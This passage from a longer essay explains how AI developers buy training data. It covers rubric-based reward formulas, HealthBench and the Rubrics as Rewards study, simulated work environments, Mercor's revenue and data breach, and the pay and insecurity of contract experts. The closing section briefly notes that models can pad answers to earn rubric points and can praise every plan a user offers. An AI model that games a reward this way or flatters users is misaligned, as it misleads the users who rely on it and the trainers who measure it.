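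$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Answer A gets $15/20 = 0.75$. Answer B meets every positive criterion but loses 10 points for the invented case, so it gets $10/20 = 0.50$.

A common training method then compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same request. If the model writes four answers with rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the average is 0.50. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before.

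The weights can change which answer wins. If the lawyer had deducted only 4 points for the invented case, answer B would have scored 0.80 and won. The judge must also detect that the case doesn't exist, which may require a search tool or a reference answer.

OpenAI's graded rules for safety used a similar weighted sum, but applied the same set of rules to many requests. A professional's rubric usually fits only one request, which makes it expensive. If a lawyer charges $100 an hour and takes three hours, the rubric costs $300. At the rate Sama charged OpenAI, the same money would buy about 1,400 one-minute comparisons. But once the rubric is written, the judge can score any number of answers to the tenant's question without asking the lawyer again.

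### An experiment with rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training on medical and scientific questions. Most of them worked at Scale AI, so a company that sells rubrics was now helping to develop the methods its customers might use.

Language models wrote the experiment's rubrics, usually with 7 to 20 criteria per question, guided by reference answers. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, with a judge model either scoring each answer using the rubric or rating it on a numerical scale without the rubric.

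On 1,000 medical conversations kept for testing, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 28% over simple ratings. With that method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of points being added up as in the tenant example. The method only matched or slightly beat rating answers by comparing them with a reference answer.

Rubrics written without a reference answer were less useful. The experiment therefore supports paying for expert knowledge, but the expert may only need to write a good answer that a model can turn into a rubric.

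### 262 physicians and HealthBench

The test conversations came from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to measure how well models answer health questions. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 scored the answers with the same formula as in the tenant example.

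OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, which was about a year old. The researchers compared the decisions of the judge, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on criteria that several physicians had reviewed. In five of the seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did.

The researchers also asked physicians to write their own answers. Without AI help, the physicians scored lower than the models. When they could start from a model's answer, they improved on answers from 2024 models but could not improve on those from April 2025 models.

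Llama 2's results did not show whether doctors would stay ahead of the models longer than vendors' labelers had. By 2025, doctors had lost their lead, at least on this test. A physician's criteria were still useful because developers could use them to train a model that already wrote better answers than the physician.

The test was somewhat unfair to the physicians, who don't normally write long replies to chatbot users. About 39% of the criteria assess completeness and only 8% assess communication quality, so a short answer that a patient would understand could lose many points.

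### Simulated workplaces

A rubric suits a written answer, but companies also want agents that can work through a task in several applications. Agents can practice this in a reinforcement learning environment, which is a simulated workplace. For example, an agent might have to refund a customer using copies of a company's email and order systems. When it finishes, a program checks whether the right customer got the right amount and whether any other records changed.

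People design the task, fill the simulated systems with realistic data and write the tests that check the result, so this work requires both programmers and people who know the job. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) points out that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had personally invested in Deeptune, which raised a question about a conflict of interest.

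By August 2026 Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in one year, nearly as much as Surge's 2024 revenue. It also notes that environments are software, so a labeling company's experience gives it no automatic advantage. Prime Intellect and Mechanize, two companies that build environments, never ran a labeling business.

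### Mercor's growth and its data breach

Three 19-year-olds started Mercor in 2023 as a recruiting service that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking the company to find professionals who could produce training data, so it decided to specialize in that.

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that make AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

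Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The company expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model makers by 2030, as it sells more to ordinary businesses. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. It also plans an office in Asia and wants Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

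Because there are so few buyers, a change in how two or three laboratories train their models can create or end work for thousands of professionals, and one vendor handles confidential projects for several competing laboratories.

In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*; Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators, but it didn't answer questions about the group's claims.

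Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). They were concerned about more than personal data, because the stolen files may have revealed how the laboratories train their models. Meta had not resumed the work by July.

### Buying comparisons by contract

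Laboratories still buy comparisons, and the terms of sale limit what they can try. Lambert, who bought such data at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the process in his book on RLHF. The buyer has to find a vendor with labelers to spare, and vendors prefer well-known customers. The two sides then agree on detailed instructions. For popular subjects such as math and programming, the buyer must reserve labelers weeks ahead and can't easily postpone the work, because the vendor has scheduled them for other projects afterward.

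Hugging Face's data came in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first weeks to correct the instructions and hoped the model would improve by the fourth or fifth. But the team's training methods weren't ready, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Lambert suspects that laboratories leave millions of dollars' worth of the data they buy unused.

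During a six-week contract, researchers can change the instructions at most five times after seeing a batch. To test ten versions of a question, they would have to buy several contracts or run the versions side by side on less data. AI judges avoid these delays. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

These arrangements favor large laboratories that can buy data continuously, and they give everyone else a reason to use AI feedback or automatic checks. Lambert says that standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study what labelers preferred.

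### Better pay, little security

The hourly rates for professionals are far above those of earlier labelers. Mercor's job advertisements offered between $10 and $150 an hour, with an average of $86 according to its website, Fortune (2026) reports. The website also said that Mercor paid experts about $2 million a day. Mercor has separately said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so the average person would earn

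$$\frac{7 \times \$2{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} \approx \$467 \text{ a week}$$

which is about five and a half hours of work at $86. Some people work much more than that and others much less, but for most of them it can't be a full-time job. Foody describes a network of more than five million experts. If 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is fewer than one in 150.

Dzieza spoke with dozens of these workers. According to ifeng.com's (凤凰网) translation of his account, one woman, whom he calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the work. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her about her résumé. Mercor then offered her a job on condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

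Katya joined several hundred people who were writing requests for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours. Nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for, but she enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. She was counting on the money to rent an apartment. After two days the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

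Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. Katya accepted and worked until she had to sleep. This time she rated chatbot conversations on whether the replies followed instructions and had a suitable tone, much like the work generalists did in 2022.

Mercor similarly closed a large project for Meta in November 2025, affecting thousands of people. Business Insider reports that the company emailed workers, giving "project scope changes" as the reason. Workers said that Mercor then offered them similar work for less money.

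Others told Dzieza that their income depended on luck and on each platform's secret measures of productivity. One screenwriter, quoted by Longreads, called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". Workers sued Surge in 2025, saying it should have treated them as employees. Mercor's Foody describes the work more positively, as a new category in which people earn money from their unique knowledge.

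Rubrics and environments increased the demand for professionals, but a weak job market also made more of them available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says the people doing this work include those facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The supply of labor may still have influenced the methods, because laboratories might have bought fewer rubrics if lawyers and scientists had been harder to hire.

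### Capability or alignment

Much of this work teaches models to do a job well rather than to be honest, safe or fair. Vendors disclose too little about their projects for anyone to measure how much work goes to each purpose, but their public statements are mostly about ability. Foody writes that laboratories want models that do economically valuable work, and that the United States has over 800 occupations with tasks that nobody has yet tested a model on.

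In August 2026, Surge's eight public benchmarks covered charts, long instructions, business workflows, professional instructions, documents, mathematics, writing and professional judgment. None is mainly about honesty, safety or values, though good professional judgment includes some of each. Surge also sells tests in which people try to make a model break its safety rules.

Some criteria serve both goals. The lawyer's penalty for inventing a court case encourages honesty. Two of HealthBench's seven subject areas are emergencies and answering when the facts are uncertain, and a doctor who writes criteria for these is doing alignment work.

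But the laboratories set general principles themselves, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The new professional workforce has probably had more influence on models' abilities than on their values.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can convey much more than a quick comparison because it includes reasons and can penalize a specific mistake. It may also be easier to check, which is what OpenAI's researchers expected of written criticisms in 2019.

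However, a judge can reward only what the rubric covers. If the lawyer forgets to penalize needless length, the model can mention everything that might earn a point. The lawyer can add a criterion after noticing the problem, much as vendors added to their image-labeling rulebooks after each unexpected case.

Some qualities can't be judged from one answer, however good the rubric, as Sparrow's bias across many conversations showed. A user may find one encouraging reply helpful and only later realize that the model praises every plan. To catch this, a laboratory would have to score many conversations together, which is possible but doesn't fit the usual format of one request and one rubric.

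Rubrics can also hide disagreement. Two doctors may weigh reassurance and completeness differently, but the model learns from whichever weights are in the rubric. HealthBench includes a set of 34 criteria that several physicians agreed were important, but most of its criteria had no such check.

Rubrics may therefore limit training much as quick comparisons did, but for a different reason. Comparisons were easy for the available workers to make and for vendors to check. Rubrics became popular because reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer and judge models can provide one. Vendors then looked for people who could write rubrics. Laboratories can also teach qualities that are hard to put in a checklist in other ways, such as by training a model on the reasons behind its principles.
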